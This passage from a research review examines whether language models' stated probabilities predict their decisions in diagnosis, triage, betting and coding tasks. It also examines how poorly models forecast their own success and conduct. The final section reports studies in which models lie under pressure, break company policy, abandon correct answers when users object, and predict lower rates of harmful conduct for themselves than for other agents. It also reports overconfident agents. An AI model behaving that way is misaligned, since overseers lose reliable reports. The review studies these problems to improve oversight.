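| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 0.112 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 0.052 | 0.108 | 0.110 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 0.074 | 0.218 | 0.097 |

The discrepancies that Yamin and colleagues call small for the strongest models are small in terms of prediction error, but even a 5% reduction in error can correspond to a large difference in illness rates between treated and untreated patients. Suppose a model reports a 0.3 probability of illness for each of 200 patients and treats half of them. If 40% of the treated patients and 20% of the untreated ones are ill, predicting illness from the model's treatment decision as well as its reported probability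 reduces the error by only 4.8%. In the same example, a 15% reduction corresponds to illness rates of about 48% and 12%.

These averages cover only four tasks each, and the 95% confidence interval includes zero for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. The results vary widely by task. Adding the action reduced the error by about 30% for Llama on the diabetes task, but made the predictions slightly worse for DeepSeek on the crying infants task, even though that combination failed the direct test of independence.

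Miscalibration doesn't explain the failures. Yamin and colleagues recalibrated the reports with isotonic regression, which replaces each report with a corrected probability and never reverses the order of two reports. Sufficiency still failed, and the estimated dependence between action and outcome rose in 15 of the 16 combinations. One likely reason is that isotonic regression often gives neighboring reports the same corrected value. This removes distinctions between patients that the action can still partly reflect.

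The results for monotonicity were better. The reports were sorted into five groups, and in 9 of the 16 combinations, choices clearly shifted toward the actions that illness favors at every step from one group to the next. In six others, the data were compatible with a shift of zero at some step. Only Llama on fever violated the condition, and its statistic was just −0.011.

No model passed clearly on diabetes, probably because some of them hardly varied their choices. For instance, the actions of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning added nothing to the prediction of the outcome, as one would expect if it did the same thing for nearly every patient. Llama's choices on crying infants shifted more strongly with its reports than those of any other combination of model and task, yet they also had the highest estimated dependence on the outcome. So a model's choices can follow its reports closely and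 still depend on information that the reports omit.

Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the reports were stable. They told the models that their estimates would be scored by squared error, which shouldn't change an honest report. GPT-5's and DeepSeek's reports changed no more than one would expect from repeating the original prompt. Llama's changed by 0.22 on average, and by 0.25 on diabetes, where repeating the prompt usually changed its answer by only about 0.04. An evaluator predicting Llama's choices would first have to decide which of the two probabilities to use.

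The last test checked coherence as in the earlier smoking example, but using other facts about the patient. The models' direct answers were usually much further from the weighted average than those of a random forest trained on reference probabilities, and no model was consistently the best. Models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well here, so a coherence benchmark is a poor substitute for testing decisions.

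### Inferring costs from choices

Sufficiency and monotonicity don't determine which action a model will choose for a given patient, because that also depends on how it weighs different mistakes. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin and colleagues returned to the four diagnosis tasks and the same models to estimate the costs that best explain each model's choices. They treated each model as a softmax agent with separate costs for a miss, a false alarm and a deferral. Only the ratios between these costs can be estimated, because multiplying all three by ten has the same effect on choices as reducing the randomness tenfold.

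Yamin and colleagues counted how often the model took the action with the lowest expected cost at its reported probability. They did this separately for costs inferred from its choices and for costs the model reported when asked. They also had the model decide again with a probability written into the prompt, either its own earlier report or a reference value calculated from the data, and inferred new costs for each version.

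| Model | Costs the model reports | Inferred costs | Inferred costs, own probability in prompt | Inferred costs, reference probability in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% | 90% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% | 91% |

With an ordinary prompt, the inferred costs and the reported probability accounted for 61% to 82% of choices. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning reached 99% on diabetes, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, since Yamin and colleagues note that in some settings models deferred almost every time. If a model always defers, a deferral cost near zero predicts all of its choices, and the reported probability adds nothing to the prediction.

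When the models were asked how bad each kind of mistake was, their answers were a much worse guide to their choices. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, these answers predicted 24% of choices, fewer than picking one of the three actions at random would. The models tended to overstate how much worse they considered a miss than a false alarm. A model's choices are therefore better evidence of how it weighs mistakes than its own account.

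GPT-5 with high reasoning followed a single rule in every case when the prompt included its own probability, and 75% of the time when it didn't. So it could apply a rule consistently when given the number. But including the probability also changed the rule the models followed, making them defer less, as if the penalty for deferring had increased.

Yamin and colleagues confirmed this by predicting how much the reference probabilities should reduce each model's losses. If the reference probability replaced the model's own and the costs stayed the same, the predicted and actual reductions should be positively correlated, but their correlation was −0.26. When the calculation also allowed the costs to change, the correlation was 0.75. This is a problem for a developer who has an agent write down its confidence before each action, because the agent may then behave differently from one that never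 states a number.

Writing costs into the prompt worked more as intended. Predicted improvements correlated at 0.56 with actual ones when the predictions assumed that each model adopted the stated costs exactly, and at 0.91 when they used the costs each model seemed to adopt. Most of the shortfall therefore came from models adopting the stated costs imperfectly. GPT-5's cost ratios moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and in 25% with minimal reasoning.

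Yamin and colleagues tested whether mentioning a decision's stakes in the belief question makes the answer a better predictor of that decision, using decisions made with stated costs. Adding the costs to the belief question changed the reported probabilities by 0.11 to 0.22, while repeating the plain question changed them by 0.09 to 0.11. By the sufficiency test, the reports given with the stakes in view were worse for GPT-5 and especially DeepSeek, and slightly better only for Llama. In this case, the plain quiz-style prompt was the better measure of what most of the models acted on, even though it looked less like the decision.

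### Emergency triage

The emergency study, *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, allows a cleaner comparison because the model has only two options and a single threshold should separate them. Yamin and colleagues asked models to decide, yes or no, whether a patient should go to the emergency department now. They used 1,248 cases: 78 patient descriptions, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's sex and race. They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, two Claude models and two DeepSeek models, each at three reasoning settings.

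For each of these 18 configurations, the paper fits the single threshold that best reproduces the configuration's decisions. Referring every patient whose probability is above that threshold generally matched 80% to 100% of the decisions. Some of this agreement would occur even if the probabilities and decisions were unrelated, since a model that refers 90% of patients agrees 90% of the time with a rule that refers everyone. This matters most when the prompt describes a miss as a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, because nearly every patient should then be referred.

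When the prompt didn't state how harmful each type of error was, the models' referral thresholds implied preferences for avoiding misses that ranged from moderate to strong, and the thresholds changed with the reasoning setting. Someone who knew only a model's probabilities could guess which patients it would refer first, but not how many it would refer. To learn how many, they would have to observe the same model's decisions at the same reasoning setting.

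Stating the costs reduced this uncertainty for some models. GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratio closely at every reasoning setting, and GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models did so when they reasoned. When GPT-5-mini reasoned minimally and the DeepSeek models didn't reason, their thresholds stayed in a narrow range regardless of the stated ratio. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always adjusted their thresholds in the right direction but by too little, especially when the stated ratio was extreme.

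Yamin and colleagues then gave the models the threshold itself, such as 0.09 for a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm, and got similar results, so calculating a threshold from how bad each error is can't be the main difficulty. In the experiment by You and colleagues, by contrast, models made much better choices when the prompt included the results of the arithmetic. A model that answers yes or no without reasoning may never form a probability to compare with the threshold.

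Most configurations ranked patients well but were poorly calibrated. If 20% of the patients to whom a model gives a 5% chance of needing emergency care do need it, a model that faithfully applies a 9% threshold will send home people it should refer. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital could review a sample of its own cases, find the cutoff that works best on the model's reported probabilities, and have ordinary software apply it. The hospital would then depend on the ranking staying reliable over time, but not on the model's decisions matching its reported probabilities.

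### One belief behind sixteen answers

All these tests treat one reported probability as the model's belief. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder instead assume that each answer imperfectly reflects an underlying belief, and ask whether a single number per case can account for many different answers. If it can, an observer can estimate that number from some answers and use it to predict the rest.

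They ran nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains:

- **Kidney disease.** The model sees a patient's age, weight, medical history and similar details, and decides whether to recommend screening for chronic kidney disease.
- **Werewolf.** In this party game, players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. The model reads a transcript from one player's point of view and decides whether to vote a certain player out.
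- **Social science.** The model reads the materials of a survey experiment with two conditions and decides which condition researchers should test further. In one example, participants read about either a rising stock market or a ranking of phone networks, then rated how well blue-collar workers were doing.

For each case, the model received 16 separate prompts, all with instructions to reason before answering. In three of them, it had to estimate a likelihood, once as a number, once as a range of probabilities and once as a phrase between "very unlikely" and "very likely". In the other 13, it had to choose between two options. One of these 13 gave no rule for deciding, four included a probability threshold, four described a bet and four specified how much worse a miss was than a false alarm.

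Smolin and Wilder matched the last three sets so that they called for the same decisions. A miss was 2, 4, 9 or 19 times as bad as a false alarm, or a winning bet gained that many points and a losing bet cost one point. These ratios give thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. At a ratio of 4, for example, a player with more than a 20% chance of being a werewolf is worth both voting out and betting on.

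The underlying belief is a number $z$ between 0 and 1, with one value for each case. The model's verbalized probability varies randomly around it:

$$a_{\text{prob}} \mid z \;\sim\; \text{Beta}\bigl(z\varphi,\ (1-z)\varphi\bigr).$$

This distribution has mean $z$, and a larger $\varphi$ means less noise. At $z = 0.3$ and $\varphi = 20$, the reports have a standard deviation of 0.1. For each decision prompt $j$, the log-odds of taking the action rise with the log-odds of the belief:

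$$\log\frac{\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z)}{\Pr(a_j = 0 \mid z)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0.$$

The model acts half the time when the log-odds of $z$ equal $-\alpha_j/\beta_j$, so that value of $z$ is its actual threshold for the prompt. The slope $\beta_j$ measures how sharply its behavior changes around the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and the belief is 0.3. The model then acts 63% of the time if the slope is 1 and 83% of the time if it is 3. With a very steep slope, it would act almost always above the threshold and almost never below it.

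The equations require a positive slope, which makes them monotonic. They also treat the 16 answers as independent given $z$, so $z$ has to account for everything the answers have in common. Without such restrictions the exercise would prove little, because a single real number could in principle encode any pattern of behavior.

Smolin and Wilder estimated the thresholds, slopes and noise on most of the cases and tested the predictions on a fifth of them. For each test case, they estimated $z$ from the three likelihood answers and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, which extends AUROC to answers with more than two values. A score of 0.5 again means the predictions are no better than guessing.

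For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 in all three domains, and the predictions explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models scored much lower, broadly in line with their general ability. Smolin and Wilder also tried using two underlying numbers per case instead of one, and allowing a more flexible relation between belief and choice, but neither change improved the predictions.

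This result doesn't necessarily mean that $z$ is a probability the model computed. If a model answered every question about kidney disease using only the patient's age, one number would also predict all 16 answers well. Either way, $z$ would predict the model's answers to further questions of the same kind.

Smolin and Wilder also ran a version of the sufficiency test. Among capable models, the decisions carried little information about the true outcome beyond $z$. But this version was easier to pass than the one Yamin and colleagues applied to a single report, because Smolin and Wilder estimated $z$ from all 16 answers, including the decision under test.

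### How much one number is worth

A developer is unlikely to ask 16 questions about every case. So Smolin and Wilder compared predictions based only on the verbalized probability with predictions based on all the other answers, and calculated

$$\frac{\text{concordance from the probability alone} - 0.5}{\text{concordance from all other answers} - 0.5}.$$

For the best models, the verbalized probability alone retained over 90% of the above-chance concordance that all the other answers gave. If those answers gave a concordance of 0.90, where chance is 0.50, the verbalized probability would give at least 0.86. For weaker models, it lost much more. This is the strongest evidence so far that a quiz-style prompt can predict decisions, because once the thresholds and slopes are known, the observer needs only one verbalized probability per case.

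Smolin and Wilder's result is compatible with the failure of sufficiency that Yamin and colleagues found in all 16 diagnosis combinations. Smolin and Wilder measured how well the report predicts the action, while Yamin and colleagues measured whether the action gives any information about the patient beyond what is in the report. A report could predict nine in ten choices correctly, and the remaining choices could still depend on symptoms that the report didn't reflect.

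The thresholds and slopes came from earlier examples of the same prompts, which a developer may not have. Smolin and Wilder therefore also predicted answers to kinds of prompt that they had left out of the estimation. To do this, they replaced the separate thresholds with the one each prompt called for, $\tau_j$, and used the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for every prompt:

$$\log\frac{\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z)}{\Pr(a_j = 0 \mid z)} = \alpha + \beta\left[\log\frac{z}{1-z} - \log\frac{\tau_j}{1-\tau_j}\right].$$

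Predictions of a model's decisions could be fitted to prompts about costs and thresholds and tested on bets, or fitted to Werewolf and social science and tested on decisions about kidney patients. For the most capable models, AUROC was close to 1 even when the framing and the domain were both new, and the predictions explained around 60% to 80% of the variation. Estimating $z$ from the likelihood answers alone gave similar results, except that predictions for Werewolf explained less of the variation. For weaker models, predictions were much less accurate than when they were fitted to examples of the same prompts.

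The reason is partly that weaker models used different thresholds for equivalent choices, often requiring a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the same risk in another form. A cutoff that works for one wording can therefore fail for another. The reluctance to bet isn't necessarily a mistake, since a cautious person might also want better odds before gambling. This framing effect was largely absent in the strongest models. Of the three models that Smolin and Wilder examined in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra had the thresholds closest to the instructed ones.

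Two features of the study limit how far its results extend. Smolin and Wilder dropped any case in which a program couldn't read all 16 answers, which removed 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B. If that model also behaved more erratically in those cases, its results are too favorable. And no prompt stated a threshold above one in three, but a developer who lets an agent delete files or send money would want it to be at least 90% sure. The triage study did include thresholds that high, and there the Claude models didn't move as far as instructed.

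### Different reasoning, different beliefs

Eliciting the probability and the decision in separate conversations limits how well the probability can predict the decision, because the model may reason its way to different beliefs in each. Smolin and Wilder measured this effect in Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per domain, they had the model write five separate passages of reasoning about how likely the event was, without asking for a number. They then continued from each passage five times, asking for a probability each time.

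The passage accounted for about half of the variation in answers to the same case. That figure excludes differences between cases, so reports from separate conversations can still rank patients or players well. If a model's answers to one case have a standard deviation of 0.1 and half of that variance reflects its beliefs, then its beliefs in two separate conversations typically differ by about 0.1. With a decision threshold of 0.2, a difference of that size doesn't matter when the probability is 0.9, but it can easily reverse the decision when the probability is 0.25.

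Smolin and Wilder also asked all 16 questions after each of 20 passages. Likelihood answers and decisions predicted each other better when both followed the same passage, in some cases by a large margin. An evaluator who wants the best forecast of a particular decision should therefore ask for the probability after the agent's own reasoning, in a copy of the conversation so that the question can't influence the agent. Neither model in this test was among the strongest, and the size of the effect may differ in models that reason for much longer.

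### Why the bets looked worse

In the betting experiment by Pal and colleagues, no model chose the side its probability favored more than 79% of the time, and some did so in less than half of their bets. It's tempting to conclude that models have simply become more consistent since then. Smolin and Wilder's results support this in part, since concordance rose steadily with capability and their small models, which are closest to the small ones that Pal and colleagues used, were hard to predict. But newer models can't be the whole explanation. In the revealed-preference study, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 matched their own reported probabilities and inferred costs in 61% to 82% of choices, which is not obviously better than 79%. (The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the diagnosis tasks had three options and the bets had two sides.)

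The studies also measured different things. Suppose a model's probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the payoffs call for acting above 0.2, and the model acts only above 0.4. Every case it acts on has a higher probability than every case it doesn't, so its concordance is 1. But a researcher who checks each choice against the payoffs, as Pal and colleagues did, would count 20% of the choices as wrong. Concordance would be just as high if the model ignored the payoffs and always used the same cutoff.

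Estimating a decision rule from the model's own behavior makes a similar allowance. In the triage and revealed-preference studies, a model that treats a miss as three times as bad as a false alarm counts as consistent if its choices fit that preference. Pal and colleagues specified the utility function in advance, so they made no such allowance. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), like the triage and revealed-preference studies, fitted a utility function to each model and found that choices were consistent with the models' own estimates. The best evidence that such consistency is not just a product of the fitting comes from Smolin and Wilder's predictions for new framings, which used the instructed threshold and only a general correction learned from other prompts.

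The market price also made the betting task harder because it is itself a forecast of the event, so a well-informed model's forecast will often be close to it. In the one-shot studies, the threshold was unrelated to the case, so many cases had probabilities far from it. Yamin and colleagues even chose their heart patients so that the reference probabilities covered the whole range from 0 to 1.

Suppose the probability behind each choice differs from the reported one by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the reports are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the threshold is 0.5, about 8% of choices will contradict the report. If every report is within 0.1 of the threshold, about 32% will. The same model would then look fairly reliable in a study of patients where its reports were spread evenly, and quite unreliable in a study of forecasts where they were all near the threshold.

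Framing a choice as a bet probably matters less for current models, since the strongest ones in Smolin and Wilder's study treated bets much like other decisions. But those bets had the same four payoffs for every case, and the model only had to accept or decline. Newer models didn't see a market price or choose how much to stake in any of the one-shot studies, so we can't tell from these studies how well GPT-5.6 Terra would do on the original Metaculus bets.

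Stated probabilities and decisions can disagree even when the choice is simple. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) gave models the option of not answering a question and stated a penalty for wrong answers. The models kept answering when the penalty was high, and lost far more than they would have by declining whenever their own confidence was low. As in the experiment by You and colleagues on requests for help, the reported probabilities were informative, but the models used the wrong cutoff. The triage results suggest that reasoning before the choice helps with this, but that some capable models still adjust too little.

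### What a single structured question leaves out

In these studies, models made each choice by answering one structured question. The prompt named the event that mattered, such as whether Jamie is a werewolf, and the belief question asked about the same event. By contrast, an agent asked to clean up a server in deployment has to decide whether to delete a folder, and the right choice may depend on whether a backup exists, whether another program uses the files, and whether the user meant that folder. A researcher who elicits a probability for only one of these may find that it doesn't predict whether the agent deletes the folder, even if the agent acts consistently on all of its beliefs.

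The prompts also listed the options, usually two. An agent on a real task could instead look for a backup, copy the folder first or ask the user, and which of these it thinks of may affect the result more than its probabilities do. The value of looking first depends on what the agent expects to find, so the probability it gives for the final outcome isn't enough to predict whether it will look. The diagnosis tasks let models defer, but deferring ended the case without producing a test result or a second opinion.

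The researchers also often told the models how to decide. Many of Smolin and Wilder's prompts stated a threshold or payoffs, and the triage prompts that stated costs told the model that it had training in decision analysis and should minimize expected cost. Users rarely write such instructions. The prompts that gave no costs were the closest to ordinary use in any of the studies, but in the triage study the cutoff was hardest to know in advance for those prompts.

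Finally, the model made each decision in isolation, without seeing the results of earlier choices or having earlier mistakes in its context. Smolin and Wilder call tasks beyond single decisions an important subject for future work, and their branching experiment suggests why the results might not carry over to such tasks. In that experiment, a few paragraphs of the model's reasoning were enough to shift its beliefs about an unchanged case. An agent that has worked for an hour has much more of its own reasoning in context, and the case itself has usually changed.

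## Models' forecasts of their own success and behavior, compared with what they do

In the medical studies, the uncertain event was a fact about a patient. An agent deciding whether to take on a job has to estimate its own chance of success. Users may also want to know in advance how the agent will behave, for instance whether it will cheat. Models usually overestimate their chance of success, but their choices are consistent with their estimates. They predict their own behavior much less well, and a model's predictions fit other models' behavior about as well as its own.

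### Predicted success on coding tasks

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut) reports three experiments on Llama, GPT and Claude models, the newest being GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first, each model read 1,140 short Python tasks from the benchmark BigCodeBench and gave the probability that it would solve each one in a single attempt. The prompt included a warning that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake". The model then attempted each task in a conversation separate from the one in which it gave its forecast.

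Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve, but most did better than chance at ranking tasks by how likely they were to solve them. More capable Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones, while the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. Barkan and colleagues turned off hidden reasoning because a reasoning model could solve the whole task before giving its forecast, so the results may not apply to models that think at length before they answer.

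### Nine contracts

In the second experiment, the model also had to decide whether to accept each task. It played a software contractor and received nine offers in a row, each for one Python task. If it accepted, it earned $1 if its code passed every test and lost $1 if the code failed any. It learned the result before the next offer, and all earlier offers stayed in the conversation.

Barkan and colleagues drew the offers from 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed, with small adjustments for the two newest models. Nine offers that are each solvable or unsolvable can come in 2⁹ = 512 orders, and every model went through all of them once. Half the offers at each position were therefore solvable, and the average profit per offer in dollars is

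$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(\text{share of solvable offers accepted} - \text{share of unsolvable offers accepted}\bigr).$$

A model that accepts everything or declines everything makes nothing, and a perfect forecaster makes 50 cents per offer.

All the models stayed overconfident, predicting success on more than half of the offers even when they could see their earlier failures. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its choices, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its forecasts only a little and got no better at ranking tasks, but by the fifth offer it accepted only about half the time, and its profit rose. Being selective is profitable even with a mediocre ranking. For example, a model that accepts 65% of the solvable offers and 35% of the unsolvable ones makes 15 cents per offer.

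A model's probabilities can predict its decisions even when acting on them leads to poor results. If a model gives every task an 80% chance of success and accepts every offer, its choices are fully consistent with its forecasts. By its own estimate it should make 60 cents per offer, but it makes nothing. Its forecasts would help someone predict what it will do, but would mislead them about whether to give it the job.

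### Inferring a utility function from the choices

A contractor who cares only about expected profit should accept any offer with more than a 50% chance of success. Barkan and colleagues instead let the cutoff depend on the model's profit so far, $w$. For each value of $w$, they found the cutoff $p_T(w)$ that best separated accepted from declined offers. These cutoffs reproduced nearly all of every model's decisions.

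They then worked out a utility function $u$ for each model. An agent whose estimate is exactly at its cutoff should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so

$$p_T(w)\,u(w+1) + \bigl(1-p_T(w)\bigr)\,u(w-1) = u(w).$$

Setting $u(0)=0$ and $u(1)=1$ makes it possible to calculate the other values one at a time. With a cutoff of 0.6 at zero profit, for example, the equation becomes $0.6 + 0.4\,u(-1) = 0$, so $u(-1) = -1.5$. Losing a dollar is then one and a half times as bad as winning one is good. Rearranging the equation gives

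$$\frac{u(w+1)-u(w)}{u(w)-u(w-1)} = \frac{1-p_T(w)}{p_T(w)}.$$

When the cutoff is above 0.5, each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, which economists call risk aversion. Barkan and colleagues found risk aversion in every model at every level of profit. They conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given the models' own estimates, and that the poor results came from those estimates.

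The paper's finding that every model's utility rises with profit is weak evidence of rationality, though the paper counts it as a sign. The rearranged equation makes utility rise with profit for any cutoff strictly between 0 and 1, so this check could hardly have failed. The real evidence is how well the cutoffs fit. A cutoff also fits well when a model accepts almost everything, but that can't explain the result for Sonnet 3.5, which declined about half of the later offers.

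The high cutoffs may not reflect a dislike of risk either. The prompt told models to decline any contract they weren't confident about, and to treat an accepted contract that failed as a sign of overconfidence. A model that followed these instructions would look risk-averse. A model might also have learned that its forecasts were too high and accepted fewer contracts without lowering the forecasts, which would explain why Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate fell so much more than its forecasts. If so, a cutoff fitted to its early choices would overpredict how many later offers it accepts.

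### When the estimate and the choice share a reply

In the contract game, the model had to answer in a single line, giving its estimated likelihood of success and then its choice, YES or NO. The estimate was therefore already in its context when it chose, which could make the two agree more than they would in separate conversations.

The number may influence the choice, since "NO" would seem inconsistent after "95%". Alternatively, the model may already lean toward accepting and write a number that fits. It could also copy the pattern of its earlier replies, which remained in the conversation.

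Random variation can also make a model's stated probability disagree with its decision. Suppose a model accepts an offer when its estimated chance of success is at least 0.7, and its estimate for one task varies around 0.75 between conversations, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If asked only for the estimate, it would report a number below 0.7 in 31% of conversations, even though it would accept the offer more often than not when asked to decide in separate ones. When the model gives its estimate and decision in one line, a low number can lead it to answer "NO" as well, which removes the mismatch.

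Barkan and colleagues interpret the close fit as evidence that models reliably report the confidence that guides their decisions. The fit shows that the decision is related to a number the model has just written, but not that a number from an earlier quiz-style prompt would predict the decision equally well. Their first experiment collected such numbers for tasks from the same benchmark, but they don't report comparing them with the decisions.

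Other experiments suggest that the effect could be large. In the revealed-preference study by Yamin and colleagues, GPT-5 with high reasoning became fully consistent once the prompt included its own earlier probability. However, a probability and a decision given in the same reply don't always agree. Models in the small-model study often contradicted a probability they had just reported. That study used the stated costs to determine the correct cutoff, whereas Barkan and colleagues accepted whichever cutoff fitted best.

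In the small-model study, Yamin and colleagues addressed the problem by averaging five probabilities from separate conversations. In the example above, averaging would reduce the share of reports below the cutoff from 31% to about 13%.

### Confidence during and after long tasks

The third experiment by Barkan and colleagues used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes a reported problem in an existing software project. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls. It estimated its chance of solving the task after each call and again after submitting its work.

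All ten models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve and slowly on tasks they would fail, so their ranking of tasks by chance of success improved at first, then became worse than it was at the start. For most of the OpenAI models, the ranking improved as they worked. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

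In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro. They asked a second agent running the same model, rather than the agent doing the work, to estimate the probability of success. The second agent could read the project's files but not run code. It gave its estimate either before the work began or after reading the finished patch. In a third version, they prompted it to look for bugs in the patch before estimating.

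| Model | Actual success | Forecast before | Forecast after | Forecast after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The forecasts were also poor at ranking tasks by likelihood of success, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.64. Reading the patch didn't improve the forecasts and may have made them worse. In one case, the agent gave itself a 45% chance of success before starting because it was unsure of the browser engine's name for a setting. After reading a plausible patch, it gave 82%, but the patch failed.

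These errors would matter to a developer who automatically accepts patches above some confidence level. In ordinary reviews, 72% of the failed patches got a forecast of at least 70%, so a 70% cutoff would accept most of them. Telling the agent to look for bugs reduced that share to 45%. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered forecasts for good and bad patches about equally, so it corrected the average forecast without better separating good patches from bad ones.

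Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast of success fell during the task, from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which is below its actual success rate. But it fell slightly more on tasks that succeeded than on those that failed, so stopping the agent when the forecast dropped would not have helped. Sonnet models in the earlier study grew more confident as they worked. Opus 4.5 may differ because its tasks were harder, or because a second agent judged a record of the work instead of the agent judging itself.

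Newer results show the same overconfidence. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks gave themselves a 77% chance of success on average but succeeded 31% of the time. By the end, their confidence had fallen to 65%. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to forecast their success before they started two sets of command-line tasks. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. On the harder set, the models' forecasts were lower, but their success rates fell by more.

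None of these studies of long tasks tests whether an agent acts on its forecast, for example by giving up or asking for help when it forecasts a low chance of success. The forecasts also may not be suited to predicting single actions. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that an agent's confidence should refer to eventual success, because many routes can lead to a solution and it is often unclear whether a single step is correct. But an agent can be 90% sure of finishing a job and still be unsure about its next command, and only its uncertainty about the command would explain why it stops to check a file.

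### Forecasts of conduct

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict properties of their own answers to a prompt, such as whether the answer would be an even number or the more wealth-seeking of two options. They then ran the prompt in a separate conversation to check. At first, models did no better than always guessing the most common answer. After GPT-4o was trained on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, its accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

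A model trained this way also predicted its own behavior better than a different model did after training on the same record. Llama 3.1 70B beat GPT-4o by 17 percentage points at predicting Llama's behavior. Binder and colleagues take this as evidence that a model has access to facts about itself that an outsider lacks. The models still struggled to predict anything that depended on a long output, such as a story. Most of the forecasts were single answers rather than probabilities, although Binder and colleagues also found that models trained to predict themselves were better calibrated.

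*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that a model could predict itself better than another model can without any introspection, because the two may differ in their training data or in how they learn. In its own experiment, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models judged in words whether sentences were grammatical, and a model's judgments matched its own token probabilities no better than they matched other models'.

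Models may be especially poor at predicting their own decisions. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test by Laine and colleagues in which two decision rules fitted a situation equally well. When asked which rule they would use, models were right only slightly more often than chance.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran the largest test of this kind, with nine evaluations and twelve model configurations, including versions of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. The evaluations covered behaviors such as lying under pressure, breaking company policy and giving up a correct answer when a user objects. For each situation, a model predicted how often it would behave in a certain way. Each predicted rate is a probability, such as the model's chance of giving in to an objection on a randomly chosen law question.

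They compared the predictions with measured rates, and with predictions that didn't depend on the model knowing itself:

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with measured rates |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
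| The model, about AI agents in general, after seeing them | 0.28 |
| Other models, each about itself, after seeing them | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

A model's answers about itself were no better than its answers about AI agents in general, and worse than other models' answers about themselves. For example, Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give up a correct answer in any subject, so its forecasts couldn't show which subjects it was more likely to do so in. Larger models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but not at identifying their own tendencies.

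The one clear effect of asking about "you" was that models predicted rates of harmful conduct about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent, given the same description. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a statement such as "I would not" should not reassure anyone. They suggest asking about AI agents in general instead, or measuring a similar model.

Noise in the measured rates limits how high these correlations can go, but when the model saw the exact questions, its forecasts typically reached only about a quarter of the correlation that a perfect predictor would have achieved. On the agentic evaluations, the model saw only the opening situation, so it had to predict a long interaction as well as its own tendencies.

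This contrasts with the results of Smolin and Wilder, in which a strong model's probability for a fact about a patient predicted its decision well. The two studies use different measures, but another plausible reason for the difference is that a model can use a probability of kidney disease to decide about screening even if it has no information about its own habits. Predicting how often it will give in requires that information, and Blandfort and Pawar point out that ordinary training doesn't reward models for having it.

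Blandfort and Pawar tried to improve four models' predictions of their own behavior by training them on records of that behavior. The models learned to predict the kind of conduct covered by the training, but the training also changed that conduct, so their new forecasts partly described how they had behaved before. Showing a model its own record without training improved its predictions a little, but another model given the same record made better predictions.

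Forecasting a single choice is closer to the decisions in earlier sections than forecasting a rate over many situations. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) describes a test in which a model reads an ethical dilemma with two possible actions and predicts the probability it will assign to each after reasoning step by step. The model then reasons through the dilemma, so the test can show whether it anticipates the effect of its own reasoning.

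Many other studies use questionnaires, which usually don't ask for a probability. In *AgentHabit* (2026), 14 models picked the description that best fit how they usually handle everyday tasks, and their answers only partly matched what they did. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) had models rate their agreement with statements about their traits. For several traits, higher ratings went with less of the corresponding behavior.

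### Stated principles and actual choices

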